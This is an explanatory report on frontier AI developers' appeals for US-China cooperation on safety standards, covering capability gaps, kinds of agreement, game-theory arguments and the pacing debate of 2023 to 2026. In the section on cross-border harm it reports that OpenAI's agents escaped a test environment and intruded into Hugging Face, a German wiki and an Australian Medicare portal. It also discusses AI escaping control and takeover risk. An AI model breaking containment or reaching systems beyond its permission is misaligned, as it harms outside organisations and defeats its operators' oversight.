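# Frontier AI developers' calls for US-China cooperation on safety standards, and what they have achieved

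## The developers, the two governments and the meaning of a safety standard

The most capable AI systems come from a small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Since 2023, the heads of several American companies have asked governments to set safety rules for their industry and argued that the rules should apply to Chinese companies too. Often the same people have said that the United States must stay ahead of China. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to open a regular dialogue on AI, which is far short of a rule that companies in both countries would have to follow.

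### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. The American ones are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google with its laboratory Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. All five and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies also build large models.

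Among Chinese developers, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) ranked Alibaba, which makes Qwen, first, with DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of GLM) close behind. The order has since changed. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important releases in which every entry for the first eight months of 2026 comes from Z.ai or Moonshot.

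These Chinese companies mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run. The strongest American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through servers the developer controls. There are exceptions in both countries. Alibaba kept its largest Qwen3 model closed, and Amazon has published the weights of a large model, Ergo. But the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so measurements of the gap between open and closed models also give a fair idea of the gap between the two countries.

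### How far apart they are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that distance in days. He took an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The measure also excludes models that companies use internally and have not released, so the distance between the laboratories themselves could be different.

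Estimates of the lag are higher for hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* (October 2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had put the lag of two slightly older Chinese models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what the models can do. In tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's July model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks that involved writing an attack on a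 web browser's engine, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

These figures depend a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that published questions end up in training data. The lag is also not always longer in hacking. CAISI, the American government's testing office, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 to be about level with an OpenAI model from December 2025 overall, but with an Anthropic model from February 2026 on hacking.

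Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November 2026 that the gap could widen to nine months, for two reasons. The first is compute, the computing power used to train and run models. American export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Washington had just tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent such chips to Chinese companies. The second is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American developers have made this harder, though several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to it. The nine-month figure is a projection, unlike the three months that Raschka measured. The size of the lead matters for any proposal to slow down, because it is roughly how long an American company could wait before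 a Chinese one caught up.

### Four kinds of cooperation

A safety standard is an agreed rule or test, which may be voluntary or binding, for how a company develops, evaluates, secures or releases a model. "Cooperation on safety standards" between the United States and China could therefore mean several things that differ greatly in what each government would have to give up.

The most modest kind of safety standard is a set of shared technical tests. Two governments measure models in the same way and compare results, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3, but neither has to act on what it finds. A permanent organisation that writes the tests and judges whether a model passes is a standards body.

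A common rule for release sets out what happens when a model fails a test. For example, both governments might forbid any company to sell a model, or publish its weights, if the model failed an agreed test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. Each country would then give up some freedom to decide what its own companies may release.

An agreement to limit development applies earlier, while the model is being trained. Its mildest form is pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that checkpoints should take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. Part of the worry is recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Such progress could be too fast for safety testers to keep up with.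 A limit also needs a unit of measurement. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. His proposal appears in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Incident notification is an arrangement for one government to tell the other about a serious AI incident. The United States proposed one for certain national security incidents during the talks of September 2026. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, but not on how to build or sell AI. American agencies wrote a definition for their own companies in October. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a "control incident" occurs when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the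 operator's limits or security measures. The definition excludes attacks that a hacker orders an agent to carry out, though a foreign government might well want to hear about them.

These arrangements also require different amounts of verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. A government would need to see inside a foreign company's data centres, or find some substitute, to know whether the company was training too large a model.

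### Who makes the rules

The US federal government tests frontier models under agreements with their developers, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The centre's official name became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier partnerships. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can assess the models' underlying capabilities.

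According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It is the office with the most expertise in common tests, but its instructions are to compete over standards, which bears on any dealings with China. Its official tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include testing "adversary" systems for hidden malicious behaviour and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

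The White House has added voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release. Officials finished the order's testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published it. The accord that the six companies signed later that month provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. California's SB 53, a binding state law signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

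China has binding national rules, but they apply at a different point, when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. These rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, have been in force since August 2023. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that some companies must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch, they must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators may also inspect the service's training data and algorithms.

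China also has guidance from TC260, the national technical committee that writes its cybersecurity and AI safety standards. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers several of the dangers that American developers talk about, including recursive self-improvement, but companies are not legally required to follow it. There is a gap between the binding measures and the guidance that matters for the Chinese companies in particular because, as Zhao pointed out, a developer that only publishes a model's weights may not clearly be providing a service to the public.

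A Chinese company that runs a public chatbot has legal duties that no American federal rule matches. The American tests assess dangerous capabilities more directly, but they depend on the companies' consent. Neither system gives an independent evaluator a legal right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. Both governments could adapt existing procedures to an agreement on releasing models, but they would need new powers to limit development.

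### Official and unofficial dialogue

Official dialogue means talks between the two governments, whose representatives can make commitments on behalf of their states. American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The regular dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 is also official.

Unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call "Track 2", brings together scientists, other experts and former officials, who speak only for themselves. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety series, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. People in these meetings can explore ideas that their governments are not ready to endorse. Zhao gave the example of AI in critical infrastructure and high-risk military settings, which experts have discussed but which he did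 not count as agreed government policy.

A chief executive's public appeal belongs to neither category. It can bring an idea to the attention of officials or experts, but it does not commit any government to anything, and a company's own promise does not bind its rivals.

### Timeline of the main appeals

The table includes appeals for an American or democratic lead as well as appeals for common rules, since the same people often made both.

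| Date | Speaker | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), to the US Senate | A licensing agency for powerful models |
| May 2023 | Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) | An international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| May 2023 | Altman, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and many others | Treatment of extinction risk from AI as a global priority |
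| June 2023 | Altman, to a conference in Beijing | Chinese researchers' help in making AI safe |
| July 2024 | Altman | A US-led coalition to shape AI's future |
| October 2024 | Amodei | A coalition of democracies that keeps the lead in AI |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Stronger export controls on chips for China |
| February 2025 | Hassabis | A joint international research centre and an inspectorate |
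| January 2026 | Hassabis | A pause, provided that everyone else joined |
| February 2026 | Altman, in New Delhi | A coordinating body like the IAEA |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | A "big policy plan", in the words of Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465* |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Pacing, with evaluators inside laboratories and measures to keep the US lead |
| November 2026 | Jakub Pachocki and Altman (OpenAI) | A shared measure of model progress, and common limits |

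## Why developers say they need China under the same rules

A company that spends three more months testing a model before release gives its rivals three months to get ahead. If they do, the company may lose customers, investors and staff, and with them its influence over how the industry builds the technology. The same reasoning applies to countries, and governments also worry about military strength. Developers who believe a slower pace would be safer have therefore asked for one on the condition that their competitors slow down too.

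In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

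Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he brought up a common objection to American AI laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and called the objection "absolutely correct".

### The argument as a game

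A two-player game shows what kind of agreement the argument calls for. Each player, say the United States and China, chooses to slow down or to race. The numbers below are hypothetical, and a higher number is a better result for that player.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other slows down | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
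| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China slows down, the United States earns 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States earns 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. Racing is better by one point either way, so the United States races whatever it expects China to do. China has the same payoffs, so it races too. Each country earns 1, though each would have earned 3 if both had slowed down.

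Each side gains by breaking a promise to slow down, even when it is certain that the other will keep its word, so the promise has to be enforced. A penalty of more than one point for racing makes slowing down the better choice whatever the other side does. The penalty must be larger if a side can hide its cheating. With an even chance of getting caught, it has to exceed two points.

Repetition can partly deter cheating, as a penalty would. If the two countries face the same choice repeatedly, and each answers a breach by racing from then on, a country that cheats gains one point once and loses two points in every later round. Cheating then leaves it worse off on average, as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three. But this does not deter a government that expects a lead in AI to settle the contest for good, because it does not expect another round.

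The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Here a side that races alone gets just 2, perhaps because it might lose control of the model it rushed to build. If the United States expects China to slow down, it gets 4 by slowing down too and 2 by racing. If it expects China to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Each side does best by matching the other, and neither has a reason to cheat on an agreement it expects the other to keep.

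In this case, each country needs assurance that the other will slow down. If *p* is the chance that China slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing down is the better choice once *p* passes one third. Shared test results, visits by inspectors or advance notice of large training runs could raise confidence above that level without any threat of punishment. But two countries that both prefer restraint can still end up racing because each fears that the other will.

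Which game describes the real situation depends on what a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. A government that expects lasting military dominance would score that outcome 4, and one that expects to lose control of the resulting AI would score it 2. Amodei expressed both expectations in his essay, warning that swarms of AI agents could escape human control and that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, called this a contradiction, since the essay treats the same systems as hard to control in one part and as obedient tools of the Chinese state in another. Both fears can be reasonable if control is uncertain, but they require different agreements. If Beijing and Washington see different games, a deal that only provides reassurance will leave one of them tempted to cheat.

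### Harm that crosses borders

Developers also want Chinese companies under the same rules because a model can do damage in countries whose governments had no say in its testing or release. This reason would hold even if nobody were racing.

The clearest cases so far involve an American company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents that summer. The agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics and a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents. Germany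 and Australia had no control over OpenAI's tests, just as the United States would have no control over a similar accident at a Chinese company.

Deliberate misuse crosses borders just as easily. A group that used a model to make a biological weapon would threaten both countries, whichever one had trained the model. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argued that hacking has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear attack. A country with much stronger models could use them to attack the other's banks and protect its own. The essay concluded that the two governments share an interest in strict safeguards against catastrophe, though each also has reason to fear the other's lead.

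Open-weight models make the problem harder, because a developer cannot recall a file that people have already copied. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* warned that any danger in the strongest American models will probably appear in a Chinese one about six months later. If so, an American rule that kept a dangerous capability off the market would delay its arrival by roughly six months unless China had a similar rule. The delay could still be useful if software companies used it to fix the flaws that the model could exploit.

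The argument that AI harms can cross borders supports a different standard than the race argument does. It supports shared tests and a common rule on releasing models, but neither government would have to limit how fast its companies improve their models.

### What the companies stand to gain

Critics of the developers see commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A leader gains if every company has to keep its current position. Anthropic was also preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

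Rules can also burden a company's rivals more than the company itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that only large, established companies could afford to comply with Amodei's proposals, and that open models were the greatest long-term threat to closed ones. The article also questioned the inspectors. METR, which evaluates AI models, takes no money from AI companies but gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that charity, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

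Extending the rules to China would add to these advantages. Chinese developers give away models that compete with the ones American companies sell. No open-weight model could pass a release test that required the developer to monitor the model after release and withdraw it if necessary, so the cheapest competition would disappear from every country that adopted such a test. A company that passed might be able to enter many markets with a single set of results. The amount of money at stake is hard to estimate. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, but that figure leaves out the sales American companies lose to free downloads.

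Companies that plan data centres years ahead also value predictable rules. Official approval could protect them from sudden bans and perhaps from lawsuits. David Sacks, chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting an approval process that would override product liability, the legal duty to pay for harm a product causes.

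Finally, an executive who calls for a worldwide slowdown can get credit for caution without having to slow down, if China is certain to refuse. Sacks told the two chief executives that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement, as you know".

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described a range of reactions to Amodei's essay. Some readers saw it as a marketing ploy before the share sale, while others thought its proposal did not go nearly far enough. Knowing who supports a slowdown does little to settle which reading is right. A leading company can benefit from keeping its lead and a trailing one from having time to catch up, so self-interest would explain support from Anthropic and from Elon Musk's xAI equally well. What a company gives up before its rivals do is more informative.

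Anthropic has committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This is a real concession, but a much smaller one than slowing its research. OpenAI stopped training its models for a time after the Hugging Face break-in. The pause delayed its work, but a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

How a company uses its compute would be better evidence of whether it means what it says. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. In their made-up example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research to make its models more capable, then cuts that to 19% when it slows down and moves much of the difference to serving customers. A company that called for a slowdown while its own share stayed at 64% would be hard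 to believe. One weakness of this method is that some research improves both safety and capability, so somebody has to decide how to count it.

The details of a company's proposals can also help show whether safety is its main motive. A company that mainly wanted safety could accept thresholds that exempt small developers, and evaluators with no ties to its own staff or investors. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set similar conditions for any government action, which they say should not concentrate power in a few companies or put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A company would also suggest that safety was its main motive if it kept asking for the same rules after losing its lead, and if its lobbyists asked for them in private.

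### "Go ahead"

Sacks mainly argued that the developers could slow down without China, or even Washington. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduced most of the reply he posted on 13 September 2026, just after Amodei's essay appeared. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most capable models and have said that their lead is growing. If what they see in their laboratories frightens them, he argued, they can slow down now without an exemption from competition law, a new regulator or inspectors for competitors who are not even at the frontier. He wrote that asking for these first would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system".

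He added that slowing down would be good business, because a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous legal claims, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already chosen to discipline AI companies through liability, with strict rules due to start on 9 December 2026.

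Sacks's reply is a strong answer to an executive who says that a company cannot act without a treaty. No law forces Anthropic or OpenAI to train its next model as fast as it can, and if only two companies set the pace, each has a great deal of control over it. The reply is weaker on how the two could act together. Sacks told them to stop pretending that competition law was an obstacle, and then advised them to "agree not to build" superintelligence. Competition law exists to prevent agreements of this sort, in which competitors hold back a product, and Amodei had said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for that reason.

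Liability also has limits, because it deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and an American court would struggle to collect from a Chinese developer that had given its model away. Sacks has also said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". If that is right, a slowdown by the two leading companies would be a national loss and not just their own business. His two positions are consistent only if he did not expect the companies to take his advice, or if he thought the loss to the country would be smaller than he had suggested.

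### Slowing down without China

Both versions of the game give nothing to a country that slows down alone, because they assume its rival will overtake it. But if the United States could slow down, keep most of its lead and use the time to make its models safer, it might do better than the payoff of 1 it gets when both countries race. It would then have reason to slow down even while China raced. Several analyses from the second half of 2026 reached roughly that conclusion.

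In an October analysis for Forethought, Parrack assumed that slowing down was wise on safety grounds and asked whether the United States could do so and keep its lead. As an example, he considered capping the compute that companies use for research while letting them keep selling existing models. He thought this might lose them little time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. It would also give companies time to protect themselves against espionage, since a lead is worth little if another state can steal the model.

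He argued mainly that the American advantage lies in compute. He estimated that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because some research steps have to wait for others, he estimated that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. A company with this advantage could therefore keep up with its Chinese counterpart using less than a third of its own compute, as long as their models were equally good, and spend the rest on safety, security and customers.

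He made a similar calculation for the use of AI. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI systems. This assumes that a single American programme does the matching. If three American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would only fall to 15.

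One of three objections Parrack considered is that China could pool its compute while American companies could not. Pooling would change the comparison between companies far more than the comparison between countries. He estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China, so a single American company would need a ninth of all American compute to match a combined Chinese project. American companies might then need permission under competition law to pool their own resources.

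Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. The whole argument depends on the compute advantage, and the controls have leaked before. In a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire said that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The tighter American rule on overseas data centres took effect only on 19 November 2026. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

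The last objection is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead because it cannot see inside Chinese laboratories and might notice their progress too late. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggested limiting that risk by starting with American companies alone and adjusting. The United States could reciprocate if China adopted similar rules, and loosen its own rules if China sped up. That would work only if American officials learned about Chinese progress within a few weeks or months.

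### If Chinese developers depend on American ones

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of how a US slowdown would affect China. It estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese developers could not follow the Americans closely.

The larger figure is based on compute. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how models have improved with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk put the benefit of following the leader somewhat higher. Chinese companies can also copy methods that others have shown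 to work, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price.

The analysis then covered a case in which American companies waited six more months to release each new model but continued their research at full speed. Chinese developers would be learning from models six months older than before, so they might fall back by about as much as the Americans appeared to.

How well this works depends on how much of the delay affects Chinese developers. Suppose that they are now 6.5 months behind and that, for simplicity, American companies release their models as soon as they finish them. The table shows the size at which the gap would settle.

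| How far the delay sets China back | Gap to the best model inside an American laboratory | Gap to the best released American model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Not at all | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

In the top row, customers notice no change in the ranking, and the Americans' real lead almost doubles. In the bottom row, the real lead stays the same, but a Chinese model on the market is nearly as good as an American one. So a release delay puts the companies' sales at more risk than the country's technical lead. But if Chinese developers would be only about 13 months behind without any help, a 12-month delay could not put them further behind than that, and the gap between released models would shrink to about a month. The benefit would also take time to appear, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models that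 were already public.

Delaying a release does not slow the growth of AI capabilities, so it does little to address the fear that research will outrun human control. To address that, companies would have to limit the research itself, for instance by using less compute. ChinaTalk judged that the United States would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Figures from the Institute for Progress allow a rough estimate. If sixteen times the compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. An American company that halved its research compute would therefore lose about three months of its lead, and one that cut it to a quarter would lose about six and a half months, the entire measured gap. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies less to copy, which would offset some of the loss.

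The two analyses conflict because they use different ratios of American to Chinese compute. If the right ratio is Parrack's 3.5 and not 16, the same arithmetic gives the Americans a lead of about six months from compute alone. They already have about that lead, so Chinese developers would be roughly where their own resources would put them and would gain little by following. The two ratios may compare different sets of companies, but the claim that China would slow down along with the United States depends heavily on the larger one.

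Events in the autumn of 2026 provide some direct evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models and on computing power abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to hide their models' full reasoning and to block users who seemed to be harvesting it, and Anthropic reported early signs that this had cut the harvested data by 90 to 99%. In November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, quoted unnamed sources who said that Z.ai had missed the planned date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

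This is only moderate support for ChinaTalk's view, because the sources were anonymous and a shortage of chips can cause the same delay as a shortage of data to copy. That same month, Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match the performance of much larger models. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to architectural changes. A company in its position would say this whether or not it had relied on copying, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much copying contributed.

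### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown think the US lead over China is narrower than supporters do, or that losing it would be worse. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that a country can win in AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan threatened both. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and inspections and release tests would make it harder for American companies to compete with it. This last objection applies only to rules for open models, though, because a cap on research at Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell closed models, would not have that effect.

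An older version of the case treats the lead itself as a safety measure. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned that the greatest danger is a close race, in which each side drops its precautions for fear of the other. A country that is well ahead can stop to fix a problem, unless it has already used up its lead. Amodei's own limit follows the same logic. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't settle when to use the lead, which improves safety only if the leading country slows down at some point.

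Estimates of the lead differ too. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at only two to three months in the spring of 2026, which would leave very little room to slow down. But the paper also disputed that the race has a finish line, arguing that rivals would copy advanced AI as they did nuclear weapons, on which the American monopoly lasted four years. If that is right, a country could recover from falling a few months behind, and one that slowed down alone would do better than the zero it gets in the game. But if the first country to automate AI research pulls away for good, even a short Chinese lead could become permanent.

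Nobody has said how large a lead over China would be enough for the United States to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian put the question to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead first, and none had a clear answer. She also checked several advantages that Americans attribute to China and found that most matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity does not replace the advanced chips China lacks. If the required lead grows with every new worry, the United States will never have a large enough lead to slow down.

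Some developers and analysts want a larger American lead because they think it would make an agreement with China more likely. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the United States would be most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it kept its advantage in compute, and Noahpinion also expected Beijing to cooperate more readily with a country that was comfortably ahead. Bauschard feared that Chinese leaders who saw an overwhelming American lead coming might instead act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI work before it was too late. There is little evidence yet for either prediction.

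The answer therefore depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models and chips, whether export controls hold, whether a temporary lead can become permanent, and how long a slowdown would have to last. The required length may matter most. Larsen and Dean estimated that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI-driven progress by about a year, which they thought would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control. Yet even a year is longer than nearly every estimate of the current American lead. The United States could probably slow down safely for a few months without China, but a slowdown of several years would be safe only if Chinese developers could not advance on their own or had agreed to wait.

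## From inviting China in to racing against it, 2023 to 2025

In the spring of 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described the dangers of AI as a global problem. Two years later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were telling Washington that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Critics have accused both men of inconsistency, though the charge fits one better than the other.

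### OpenAI's nuclear comparison

Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) on 22 May, six months after the release of ChatGPT. By superintelligence they meant AI far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They wanted the leading projects to coordinate, and suggested that major governments could set up a joint project or that developers could agree on a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability, an early form of pacing.

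They also thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The IAEA inspects countries to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's version would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict releases. It could find large projects by tracking compute and electricity use. Before any international agency existed, companies would voluntarily adopt some of the rules, and individual countries could then enforce them.

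The post did not mention China, although an agency with authority over every large project would have to include it. Each country would still decide what an AI system was allowed to say, so the agency would have no power over Chinese censorship, which might have made the idea easier for Beijing to accept. The post did not give the threshold or explain what would happen if a powerful country refused to admit the inspectors.

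The nuclear comparison is least helpful on that last point. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States and China as nuclear-weapon states, so both keep their weapons and choose which of their civilian sites the IAEA may inspect. An AI agency would need much more power over these two countries than the IAEA has.

### One sentence with Chinese signatures

On 30 May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

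More than 370 people had signed by the next day. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified the three as Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, also appears on the list. These were academics, and their signatures committed no Chinese developer to anything. The statement also committed the American executives to little, since it names no rule, institution or deadline.

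The statement may still have had some influence in China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern there by signing it and by attending Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, though economic growth still came first. Only part of this effect can be credited to the statement, because it came from a private charity, whereas governments attended the summit.

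### Altman's address to Beijing

Altman made his appeal directly to a Chinese audience on 10 June 2023, when he spoke by video to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy is a non-profit research institute supported by China's science ministry and Beijing's city government, according to Zheng's Bloomberg report, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* records that a deputy science minister and a deputy mayor spoke at the opening ceremony. Baidu, iFlytek and Huawei also sent speakers, so the conference included Chinese officials and developers as well as academics.

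He made two requests about governance, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). He wanted countries to write international norms and standards through an inclusive process, so that the same guidelines would apply everywhere. He also wanted them to build verifiable trust that everyone was developing powerful systems safely. Researchers could begin by sharing what they learned about safety, as long as they respected intellectual property.

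Altman asked Chinese researchers to help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The most complete quotations come from Global Times (2023), a Chinese state-run newspaper. He said that China had "some of the best AI talent in the world" and that alignment needed the best minds from everywhere. He mentioned the IAEA again and said that great powers had cooperated on important matters even in difficult times.

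He left most of the practical questions open, including who would write the standards, how much a laboratory would have to reveal for others to verify its safety, and what research OpenAI would share first. He promised that OpenAI would open-source more of its models but did not say which ones or when. He said he had "no illusions that this will be easy".

Altman also asked China's scientists for help at an awkward time. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and eight months earlier the US government had begun restricting sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers to hold the country back.

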